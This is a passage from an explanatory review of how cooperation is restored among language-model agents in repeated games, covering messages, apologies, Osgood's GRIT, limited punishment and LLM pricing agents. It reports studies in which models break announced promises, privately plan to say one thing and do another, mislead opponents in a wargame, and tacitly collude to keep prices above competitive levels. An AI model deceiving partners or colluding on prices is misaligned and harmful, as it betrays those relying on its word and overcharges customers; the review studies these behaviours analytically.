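In some messages, GPT-5 agents tried to solve that problem by proposing that neither side attack without announcing it a period ahead, which would rule out surprise. Such proposals made up 29% of GPT-5's messages, while in 49% it openly argued for attacking. These shares are a poor measure of how often GPT-5 tried diplomacy, because a peaceful game produced 20 messages and an immediate war only two, so about half of GPT-5's messages came from its two peaceful games.

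### Messages that make small models more consistent

Lorè and colleagues had 19,200 pairs of agents play ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the pairs, each agent saw its partner's message before every move. The agents used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each game came in six settings, such as business or friendship.

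On average, agents switched moves from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42% of rounds to 72%, and mutual defection fell from 25% to 8%.

Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B changed their move more than 90% of the time. Lorè and colleagues examined the pairs that alternated throughout in two of the games and found that most did so in phase, with both agents choosing A, then both B, then both A again. Most of the switching was therefore not a cycle of retaliation that messages could break up.

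Two tit-for-tat players can't alternate between cooperating and defecting in sync. Once both make the same move, they keep repeating it, and when they alternate, their moves are always opposite.

Lorè and colleagues don't report whether agents that alternated moves in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated and defected at the same time or took turns exploiting each other, but the average scores allow a rough estimate. Agents average 2 points a round in the first pattern and 2.5 in the second. Qwen cooperated in 43.7% of rounds and averaged 1.98 points, so both agents must have made the same move in about 79% of rounds. For Granite, the figure is about 59%. Turn-by-turn retaliation can therefore account for at most about a fifth of Qwen's rounds and two fifths of Granite's.

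The researchers suggest that these models may tend to avoid repeating their last answer. If so, almost any text placed before the move might disrupt the habit. In a related test, they replayed recorded decisions with different text in the prompt. A partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 13 percentage points, and four unrelated sentences, including one about the colour of the sky, reduced it by 7. For Falcon 3 7B, the unrelated sentences reduced it as much as the real message did. But the same sentences increased switching in all four models when the prompt attributed them to the partner, so the models did not treat all text alike.

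The results in Harmony also give reason to doubt that the messages worked by building trust. In this game, A is the better move whatever the partner does, so players don't need to trust a promise to choose it. Messages still raised the share of rounds in which both chose A by 26 percentage points, compared with 27 in the stag hunt, where messages should in theory help most, and 30 in the prisoner's dilemma.

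The messages also weren't really promises, because the prompt told agents not to disclose their moves. Saying "I will cooperate" would have broken the rules. For Gemma 2 9B and Falcon, the two models that alternated less regularly, general talk raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from just over 70% to about 80%. That increase is probably a better guide to how such messages affect agents that don't alternate as regularly as Qwen and Granite did.

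One follow-up experiment comes closer to testing a message sent during a conflict. The researchers varied whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, and whether its new message promised to seek mutual benefit or put its own score first. In all four models, the effect of the message depended on the partner's last move. But the researchers again measured switching, which doesn't show whether a friendly message after a defection restored cooperation.

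### One word in a stag hunt, and lessons from earlier games

The largest effect comes from a game where agents had little reason to lie. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt in which everyone got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. If anyone hunted a hare, the hare hunters got 3 points and the stag hunters got none. Hunting the stag is worth the risk only if an agent thinks each of the other three is at least 67% likely to do the same (0.67³ × 10 is about 3).

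In a stag hunt among four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by deceiving them.

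Madmoun and Lahlou contrast this with a curriculum, a series of games meant to teach cooperation. Agents played a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version of it and a public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which went into the agents' prompts for the next game.

The final test was a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each round, four players got 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before being split equally. They could then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent cost the target three. The curriculum made agents poorer:

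| Preparation | Average payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 211.7 | |
| **Short public goods game only** | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| **All the games, in random order** | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| **Full curriculum** | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| **Full curriculum with neutral lessons** | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The neutral lessons were generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Agents did well when given this advice after the same games, so the harm must have come from the content of Claude's lessons. One lesson was that defecting from the first round is the dominant strategy in very short games. That is sound advice for three rounds, but agents then applied it to a ten-round game. A summary of a partner's errors can likewise remain in use after the situation it describes has changed.

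The two headline figures come from different games, so these results don't show that messages work better than training. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in the public goods game, where contributions rose from 48% to 71% of tokens but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. They attribute the fall to agents who signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment.

That explanation may be wrong, because the games with messages seem to have been shorter. In a version where the pot quadrupled, messages led to full contributions and an average payoff of 480. Full contributions should yield 800 over ten rounds and 480 over six. If the ordinary games with messages also lasted six rounds, their payoff per round was 21.3, compared with 18.4 without messages. The increase in contributions is therefore a more reliable finding than the fall in payoffs.

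### Talking once or every round

*Playing Against the Machine* tested the effect of letting people and GPT-5.2 exchange messages, which could include explicit promises, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment had 234 participants, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to the model and 84% when they could chat with it once before the game. Chatting before every round, rather than just once, added less than one percentage point.

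This result is better evidence about starting cooperation than about restoring it. Moves were never misreported, and GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for later conversation to restore. When a person did defect, GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people do.

An experiment with human players by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), which the same paper summarises, provides better evidence that talking can repair cooperation. Players saw a signal of their partner's move that was wrong at least 10% of the time. One chat before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points when signals were most accurate. Chatting every round raised it further, mainly because players could return to incomplete agreements. With chat every round, at least 94% of players used lenient, forgiving strategies. No comparable experiment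 has yet let two language-model agents discuss a defection when signals are noisy, although agents have apologised to one another in shared software.

### How often agents break their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models departed from an announced move in 56.6% of one-round scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures overstate how readily models betray a partner, because the researchers assigned the announcements and covered every possible combination, including ones that anyone would want to abandon. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when doing so would help them without hurting the group, but 38.4% of the time when it would help them at the group's expense, as in a prisoner's dilemma. For most of the models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

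In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five copies of a model played ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, announced a move, saw the other announcements and then chose its move. Two of the games match the two cases in the theory. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap dish (3 points each) than if everyone orders the expensive one (2 points each). In weakest link, which resembles a stag hunt, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and everyone gets 5 points if all make the full effort.

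| | Diner's dilemma: word broken | Diner's dilemma: average points | Weakest link: word broken | Weakest link: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 96.7% | 2.00 | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 26.7% | 2.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 98.4% | 2.99 | 25.0% | 2.44 |

As the theory predicts, all three models kept their word more often in weakest link. But a model can keep its word without cooperating. Claude broke its word in every case in the first round of the diner's dilemma and in only 6% of cases in the second. Its payoff stayed at 2 points, so it was still ordering the expensive dish, but now it usually announced that it would. Llama broke its word but cooperated, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

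GPT-5.2 behaved very differently here from how it treated people in the other experiment. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The first-round prompt didn't mention later rounds, so agents had no reason to protect their reputation. Agents also had to state separately, in their private plans, what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In the games where agents broke their word most, over 90% of the breaks were already in these plans. In the nuclear wargame, Claude often understated in its signals what it would do next, which shows that models also mislead opponents when they know that the game will continue.

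When one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments. But when Llama agents played with copies of themselves, nearly all announced the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one, which doesn't fit that explanation. Llama may have been more willing to cooperate, whatever the others announced.

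These groups came closest to leaving mutual defection in a public goods game. Five Claude agents all broke their word in the first round and contributed nothing. By the tenth, they broke it only 8% of the time, and their payoffs imply that they were contributing about 43% of their tokens. GPT-5.2 agents became just as truthful over the same ten rounds, but by the end they contributed almost nothing. Shi and colleagues ran no games without announcements, so the Claude groups might have recovered just as well without them.

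## Apologies, compensation and unilateral concessions

A concession can be more convincing than a message because the agent making it gives up some payoff, but only if a cooperative agent would gain overall from making it and an exploitative one wouldn't. Game theorists call this a costly signal.

### How costly a concession has to be

Suppose two agents with the usual payoffs are stuck in mutual defection, and one starts cooperating. It loses 1 point in each round that its partner still defects, because it gets 0 instead of 1. After enough of these rounds, the partner cooperates too, and continues until the first agent defects again.

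The table compares two agents that might make such concessions. The patient one (δ = 0.7) does best by continuing to cooperate afterwards, which earns it 3 points a round instead of 1. The impatient one (δ = 0.4) does best by defecting on its partner's first cooperative move, which earns it 5 points instead of 1 in that round only. The table gives all values in points as of the start.

| What the partner waits for | Patient agent's cost | Patient agent's gain | Impatient agent's cost | Impatient agent's gain |
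|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 1.6 |
| One cooperative move | 1 | 4.7 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Two in a row | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Four in a row | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Both agents gain by apologising and by cooperating once, so the partner can't tell from either act which kind of agent it faces. Only the patient agent gains by cooperating twice in a row, so the partner can identify it by that. If the partner holds out for four moves, even the patient agent does better to give up. A single transfer to the partner worth between 1.6 and 4.7 points would also distinguish the two agents.

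The partner gets 5 points for every concession it leaves unanswered, so it has a reason not to reciprocate. An agent that makes concessions therefore has to keep them small or be ready to stop.

### Osgood's plan for reversing an arms race

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to start such a process with the Soviet Union. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his ground rules, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes how the steps grow. Put together, the plan works like this:

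1. Choose a small concession that the other side could not have predicted. Announce it publicly in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some way.
2. Carry it out on time, whether or not the other side has responded.
3. Continue with further concessions in different areas for a considerable time, even if tension rises elsewhere.
4. Keep the means to retaliate, and make only concessions that are cheap to reverse.
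5. If the other side makes a comparable concession, take a bigger step next time.

The concession should also be easy to copy. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, 1961), Osgood defined a unilateral initiative as a peaceful act that gives the other side a template for an equivalent one. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay, warns against concessions too large for the other side to reciprocate.

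Tit-for-tat has no equivalent of the first three steps, so two tit-for-tat players can't leave mutual defection on their own. If one of them switched to GRIT, it could restore cooperation by cooperating twice in a row, losing 1 point.

Supporters of GRIT often point to the events of 1963. On June 10, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days the two sides had agreed to install a hotline. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed. The exchange of concessions stalled by autumn, as West Germany and other allies objected and an American election year approached.

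It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center article says he was familiar with the book, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said Kennedy planned nothing beyond the speech. Both sides had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn, which gave them reason to ease tensions with or without a strategy. The episode shows that rivals can match each other's concessions, but not how much GRIT's particular rules contribute.

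### How large the first step should be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd analyzed when a concession can build trust between rivals. He concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

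*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of his model. Each player is either cooperative or an exploiter, and knows only its own type. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. A cooperative player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, while an exploiter gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so a small α means the first round has low stakes.

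Let t be the probability that the partner is cooperative, and suppose that cooperative players concede in the first round and trust only partners that do the same. An exploiter that fakes a concession loses α points whichever type it meets. It then gains 2 points in the second round if its partner is cooperative, which is 2t on average. An exploiter therefore gains nothing overall by faking if α is at least 2t.

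A cooperative player that concedes gains α + 2 points if its partner is cooperative too, and loses α if it isn't. On average, it gains from conceding as long as t(α + 2) exceeds (1 − t)α. Combining the two conditions gives the range of stakes at which only cooperative players concede:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t), for t below 1/2.

With t = 1/3, α can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. If the first round matters less than this range allows, exploiters will fake cooperation, and if it matters more, cooperative players won't take the risk. Some range exists at every level of trust above zero, which is why Kydd argued that cooperative states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls, to 0.4–0.67 at t = 0.2 and 0.2–0.25 at t = 0.1. Agents that deeply distrust each other would have to get the size of the first concession almost exactly right.

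### Concessions between people in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested conciliatory strategies on volunteers in the 1970s and 1980s, often by having them play a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. In a later experiment with 120 people and six possible moves, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT did not make it more effective.

Another experiment tested promises to cooperate made after retaliation. People cooperated more at first if the opponent had answered their penalty with an equal one than if it had taken 5 or 20 points. The advantage faded, presumably because the opponent never punished people who exploited its promised cooperation. That fits Osgood's advice to keep the means to retaliate, although promises from an opponent that had not retaliated were not significantly less effective.

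Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money under the payoff structure above. Each player had a 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 chance of being cooperative. Concessions became more informative as the stakes rose, as the model predicts. Cooperative players made fewer than 60% of the concessions when α was 0.2, and nearly 85% when it was 2.

Pairs of cooperative players also did best at intermediate stakes, but much worse than they could have. Their rate of mutual cooperation in the second round peaked at just over 40% with all levels of trust combined, and at 54% even when initial trust was high. In conditions where a cooperative player should have conceded, people defected 43.4% of the time. These defectors also learned less from a partner's concession, and guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those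 who conceded.

Signals may be least convincing to the people who most need them. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which costly signals most changed the minds of those who least needed reassurance.

Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that states can reassure each other without a specific sacrifice, simply by keeping up a cooperative public stance, if hostile states find it burdensome to hide their aims. That argument probably applies poorly to language-model agents that can plan in private without any added burden, as GPT-5.2 did in the diner's dilemma.

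### Apologies with and without compensation

The agents that apologised in the shared-software experiment often took other conciliatory steps at the same time. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies more systematically, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

Researchers chose the result of a prisoner's dilemma round and gave it to two copies of a model. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if it did, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision, such as remorse or repairing trust. Both copies then saw each other's decisions, messages and reasons, and chose their next move. The game used penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, two cooperators got 2 each and two defectors got 6 each. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

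In 8,160 of the 8,640 records, an agent could apologise without giving anything up. In most of these, the prompt described the previous round, including whether each copy had apologised. In the other 480 records, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty.

When apologies were free, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised every time it had been the victim. Claude's apologies depended on whether its partner had apologised. After exploiting its partner, a Claude copy apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the previous round, but 23% of the time if only it had. Apologies can therefore be reciprocal too, and an agent that gets none back may stop offering them.

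The table shows what happened after one copy had exploited the other. There were 30 such cases per model in which the exploiter could pay compensation:

| | Free apology: apologiser cooperated next | Free apology: victim cooperated next | Paid compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
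| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after a free apology, but their victims often defected anyway. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a failure to restore mutual cooperation. The defections might instead be part of restoring it, as in contrite tit-for-tat, where the victim retaliates once before both players cooperate again. Each scenario ended after one move, so the experiment can't distinguish a final retaliation from the start of a cycle of retaliation.

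Gemini provides the best evidence that compensation matters. In the 22 cases where it apologised without paying, it cooperated every time, but the victim cooperated in only 4. In the 8 cases where it paid, the victim always cooperated. If payment made no difference, a split this extreme would occur about once in 12,000 experiments. But Gemini chose when to pay, and the messages that came with a payment may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning the payments would show whether payment itself made the difference. GPT-5.5 paid in all but one case, so its results allow almost no comparison.

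The payments probably did not work as costly signals. A copy that defected after getting its partner to cooperate would receive a penalty of 0 instead of the 6 or 8 for mutual defection. Even Gemini's average payment of 5 was smaller than this gain, so an exploiter that gave enough weight to the next round could have made the payment and still benefited. Gemini's apologiser also cooperated just as reliably when it paid nothing, so its payment did not help predict its next move.

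A simpler explanation is that compensation of 5 points left both copies with the same penalty of 5, so the victim had less to retaliate for. In one message, Gemini described this as sharing the penalty equally. Researchers could test this explanation by having some apologisers give up 5 points without passing the benefit to the victim. This should work as well as compensation if the apologiser's sacrifice persuades victims, but much less well if victims want the penalties to be equal.

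Compensation did not help Claude or Mistral. Both copies of Claude cooperated in 3 of the 14 cases with a payment and 9 of the 16 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the failures look like confusion. The prompt labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both choose Option A as a way to cooperate. In one case, it made that proposal, perhaps sincerely, and paid 2 points, and both copies then defected.

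Mistral paid every time. The copy that paid cooperated next in 18 of 30 cases, but the copy it had defected against cooperated in only one. Mistral also paid after both copies had defected. The average payment was then 2 points, and both copies went on to cooperate in 8 of 30 cases. Both copies were in the same position in these cases, so if both paid, their payments would have largely cancelled out.

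The payoffs may explain some of the defection. In a third of the records, each player lost 5 points when both cooperated, instead of 2. Players who take turns exploiting each other also lose an average of 5 points a round, so tit-for-tat can't make steady cooperation the better choice in any game that might end. When compensation was available, Claude cooperated much less after apologising in this version than in the other two. Mistral's cooperation was also lowest in this version.

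Each model played only with a copy of itself, so the results don't show how Gemini would respond to compensation from Mistral. The payments changed the penalties that both copies saw before their next move, but no later round or final score depended on them. An agent that had to give up money or computing time might pay less often, and its partner might infer more from each payment.

### GRIT as an instruction to language models

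There is much less evidence on GRIT itself. *ALSO* (Li, Yi et al., 2026) included it among 12 instructions that a program could add to an agent's prompt during a conversation. The GRIT instruction told an agent in a deadlock to announce and make a small concession, invite a response without demanding one, and cooperate more if the other side responded well. Other instructions covered tit-for-tat, active listening and bargaining tactics. The program predicted how well each instruction would work at that point and favoured those with better predictions.

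The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and played out scenarios from Sotopia, a test of social skills in which two characters have private goals. GPT-4o scored each conversation on measures such as whether the characters achieved their goals and improved their relationship. GRIT averaged 3.90 over 58 uses, compared with 3.79 for agents without a strategy. Tit-for-tat scored 3.92, and the two best strategies scored 4.00.

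GRIT's lead of 0.11 doesn't measure its effect, because the program decided when to use GRIT and could switch instructions at every turn. All 12 strategies also scored higher than no strategy, so the gain may have little to do with unilateral concessions.

Li and colleagues also describe a conversation in which a homeowner wants a relative's partner to move out. Without added instructions, the two repeated their demands until time ran out. With the instructions, the guest agreed to look for another home and asked for a couple more weeks, which the homeowner accepted. Li and colleagues credit GRIT with the concession, but the instruction they show for that turn is to trade based on the two sides' different priorities, which more closely matches another of their strategies, logrolling.

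A direct test would start with two agents stuck in mutual defection and replace one with a program. The program could announce a concession and make it, announce it without making it, make it without announcing it, or do neither. Comparing how often the remaining agent went back to cooperating would show whether GRIT requires both the announcement and the concession. Varying the number of concessions the program makes before giving up would show how many it takes before a language model responds.

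## Limited punishment combined with reward

A player can also discourage exploitation by punishing every defection for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. If two players follow this rule, they cooperate until one defects. Both then defect for k rounds and return to cooperating, whatever happened during those rounds. Punishment doesn't give the partner a reason to retaliate, as it does under tit-for-tat, because both players treat the defections in those k rounds as a single punishment. This prevents a retaliation loop as long as they agree on when the punishment started.

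### How long the punishment has to last

With the usual payoffs, a player who defects gains T − R = 2 points once, then loses R − P = 2 points in each of the k rounds of mutual defection. With future points discounted by δ as before, defecting doesn't pay if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

The last two columns of the table show what a single mistaken defection costs each player, compared with uninterrupted cooperation:

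| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ that deters defection | Net result of defecting at δ = 0.7 | Player who erred | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | none below 1 | +0.6 | 0 | −5 |
| **2** | 0.62 | −0.4 | −2 | −7 |
| **3** | 0.54 | −1.1 | −4 | −9 |
| **Endless** | 0.50 | −2.7 | −2 a round | −2 a round |

One round of punishment is never enough to deter defection in a game that might end, so win-stay-lose-shift can be exploited. Two rounds deter defection at a lower δ than the 0.67 that tit-for-tat needs. Punishing for more than three rounds lowers the threshold by at most another 0.04, but each player loses 2 more points per extra round whenever someone makes a mistake.

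If both players err in 1% of moves and both see every error, a two-round punishment gives them about 2.91 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players and 2.97 for two generous players who forgive a third of defections. But at δ = 0.7, a player can safely forgive only 5% of defections, so a cycle of retaliation between two generous players would usually outlast the game. A punishment that ends after two rounds still deters defection at that δ.

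*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to games with a deadline, in which players can revise their moves at random moments and only the final moves count. Punishment lasts for a fixed share of the remaining time. In the paper's simulations, this rule handled errors better than grim trigger did.

### Abreu's carrot and stick

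In the 1980s, the economist Dilip Abreu showed that a punishment can be harsher than ordinary mutual defection and still be credible. Earlier theory had relied on the threat of a permanent return to ordinary competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains that under Abreu's scheme, a deviation starts a punishment phase, and any deviation from the punishment restarts the phase.

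In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, so showing how this works requires a third move, *harm*. Harm never scores its user more than defecting would, so nobody would choose it in a single round. If both players choose it, each gets −2, while a player who defects against it gets 0. Under the carrot-and-stick rule, after any defection both players harm each other for one round and then cooperate again. If either refuses, they have to repeat the harmful round.

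At δ = 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 6 points. A player who defects once gets 5, then −2, then returns to cooperation, for a total of 5 − 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. In the harmful round, going through with the punishment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 point. Refusing is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, because it only postpones the same punishment. Both players therefore prefer to go through with the punishment and return to cooperation.

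This rule works whenever δ is at least 0.4, so a single harsh round can sustain cooperation in games too short for grim trigger, which needs a δ of at least 0.5. A harsher punishment isn't necessarily better. If mutual harm took 5 points from each player instead of 2, it would deter defection with δ as low as 0.25, but the players would carry out the punishment only if δ were at least 0.625.

The return to cooperation also gives the punisher a reason to carry out its threat. GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats in the nuclear wargame, where it had no comparable reward for following through.

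### When the players disagree about what happened

A fixed punishment ends on time only if both players know when it began. Suppose each punishes for two rounds, and in round 3 B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection:

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates, but believes A defected |
| 4 | cooperates | defects to punish round 3 |
| 5 | defects to punish round 4 | defects |
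| 6 | defects | cooperates |
| 7 | cooperates | defects to punish round 6 |
| 8 | defects to punish round 7 | defects |
| 9 | defects | cooperates |

The same three rounds then keep repeating, and each player averages 2 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.5 after the same misunderstanding, so limited punishment does worse than tit-for-tat when the players see different things.

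An announcement could prevent this. If B said before round 4 that it would defect in rounds 4 and 5 and then cooperate, A could dispute the accusation but still recognise the defections as a temporary punishment. A should also defect in those two rounds. B would then gain nothing by inventing an offence, because it would get 1 point a round instead of the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation.

Competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, and they have a similar problem if one of them can't see what the other charges. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show in a theoretical model that a seller who can't reliably detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them. In their experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, two patient agents with the same data set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 7% when one agent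 had less data on its competitor's past prices, and to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit. The experiments measured prices rather than punishment, so prices may have fallen for some other reason when one agent had less data.

### Threats, promises and both together

Carrot and stick combines a threat with a promise, and each is weaker alone. Suppose A and B are stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point each, and can also use the harmful move. A wants B to cooperate and can make three kinds of offer:

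| A's offer | If B cooperates | If B defects | Lowest δ at which B keeps cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat alone:** A harms B if B defects | 0 a round, because A keeps defecting | 0 a round | B never gains by cooperating |
| **Promise alone:** A cooperates until B defects | 3 a round | 5 once, then 1 a round | 0.5 |
| **Both:** A cooperates, and a defection brings one round of mutual harm | 3 a round | 5 once, −2 once, then 3 a round | 0.4 |

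A harsher threat could force B to cooperate, but B would still be worse off than before the threat. A promise also lowers A's own payoff when B accepts it, while a threat does so only when B refuses.

The human evidence for combining limited punishment with reward is weak. The experiment described earlier, in which an opponent promised to cooperate after retaliating, suggests that a promise may lose its effect if people can exploit it without punishment. But the opponent never punished such exploitation, so the experiment can't show whether a continuing threat would have helped.

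The evidence for language models is indirect. Experiments on pricing, contracts and coercive threats each test part of the combination, but none tests whether offering a fixed punishment followed by a return to cooperation would end a cycle of retaliation between two agents.

### Pricing agents that punish undercutting

Researchers have examined punishment most closely in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw each other's past prices and kept notes from round to round. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor.

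Each unit cost 1 to make. At a price of 1.47, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The GPT-4 agents typically charged more than the competitive price. They charged most when warned against undermining profitability, and less when told that undercutting a competitor increases sales. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt with the profitability warning. The average price was 1.79, about a fifth above the competitive price.

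It is harder to tell whether fear of punishment kept prices high. The agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in their notes, but nearly all of those sentences were about avoiding one. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent's next price rose by about 0.04, so such concerns can raise prices, though only slightly.

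Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, and that the effect faded over several rounds. They interpret this as punishment followed by a return to higher prices. But after a competitor's price fell by 10 cents, an agent lowered its own by only about 1 cent with the first prompt and 0.2 cents with the second.

Two later studies give more reason to doubt that interpretation. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the stronger response under the prompt that produced lower prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b agents told to care only about the current round, which gave them no reason to punish. Even a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price somewhat when a competitor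 does.

Tran and Yu therefore tested punishment directly. They copied a market partway through a game, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the other agent's next price in the two versions. The agents in both versions used the same random draws as far as the software allowed, so a difference should come mainly from the forced cut. The table shows how much of the cut the other agent matched:

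| Agent | Share of the cut it matched | Did the forced cut lose money? |
|---|---|---|
| **A seller maximising current profit** | about 37% | |
| **GPT-5.2** | 101% | unclear |
| **Qwen3-8B with instructions to punish for one round** | 172% | yes |
| **Qwen3-0.6B after training against tit-for-tat** | 0% | no |
| **Qwen3-0.6B after training against a frequent undercutter** | 100% | in 4 of 9 training runs |

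Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested without training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 responded with clear punishment, but it kept prices high in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models also wrote about them but never carried them out.

The Qwen3-8B result comes closest to carrot and stick. The model was told to hold the high price, answer a cut with one round at the competitive price, and then return to the high price. One round of punishment isn't enough to deter defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs are different here. With the demand formula that these studies share, the best undercut from the joint profit-maximising price gains about 7.4 in profit, while one round of competitive pricing costs about 11.5, so one round deters a cut if the discount factor δ is at least 0.65. The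 result shows that a fairly small model can carry out a limited punishment on instruction, but it faced only a single forced cut from stable prices.

Two versions of the very small model Qwen3-0.6B show why high prices are poor evidence of punishment. Training against tit-for-tat taught the model to keep its own price high, but not to punish. Training against a program that often undercut it taught it to copy price cuts. Pairs of either version earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The copying version's punishment wasn't limited, because about 77% of a one-round price cut remained eight rounds later. In two of the nine training runs, copies of the model undercut each other into a price war.

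A price cut followed by recovery doesn't prove that an agent is following a punishment strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites work on simpler learning programs showing that other rules can produce the same pattern.

Garra tested ways of protecting customers. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the DeepSeek agents averaged 0.57 under the prompt that led to higher prices. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24, and a penalty that grew with persistent overcharging reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller with random prices brought it to −0.37, measured against a new competitive price for three sellers. Changing what the agents earned therefore worked better than warning them, although there were only seven runs per condition, and a third seller adds ordinary competition as well as disrupting cooperation between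 the first two.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

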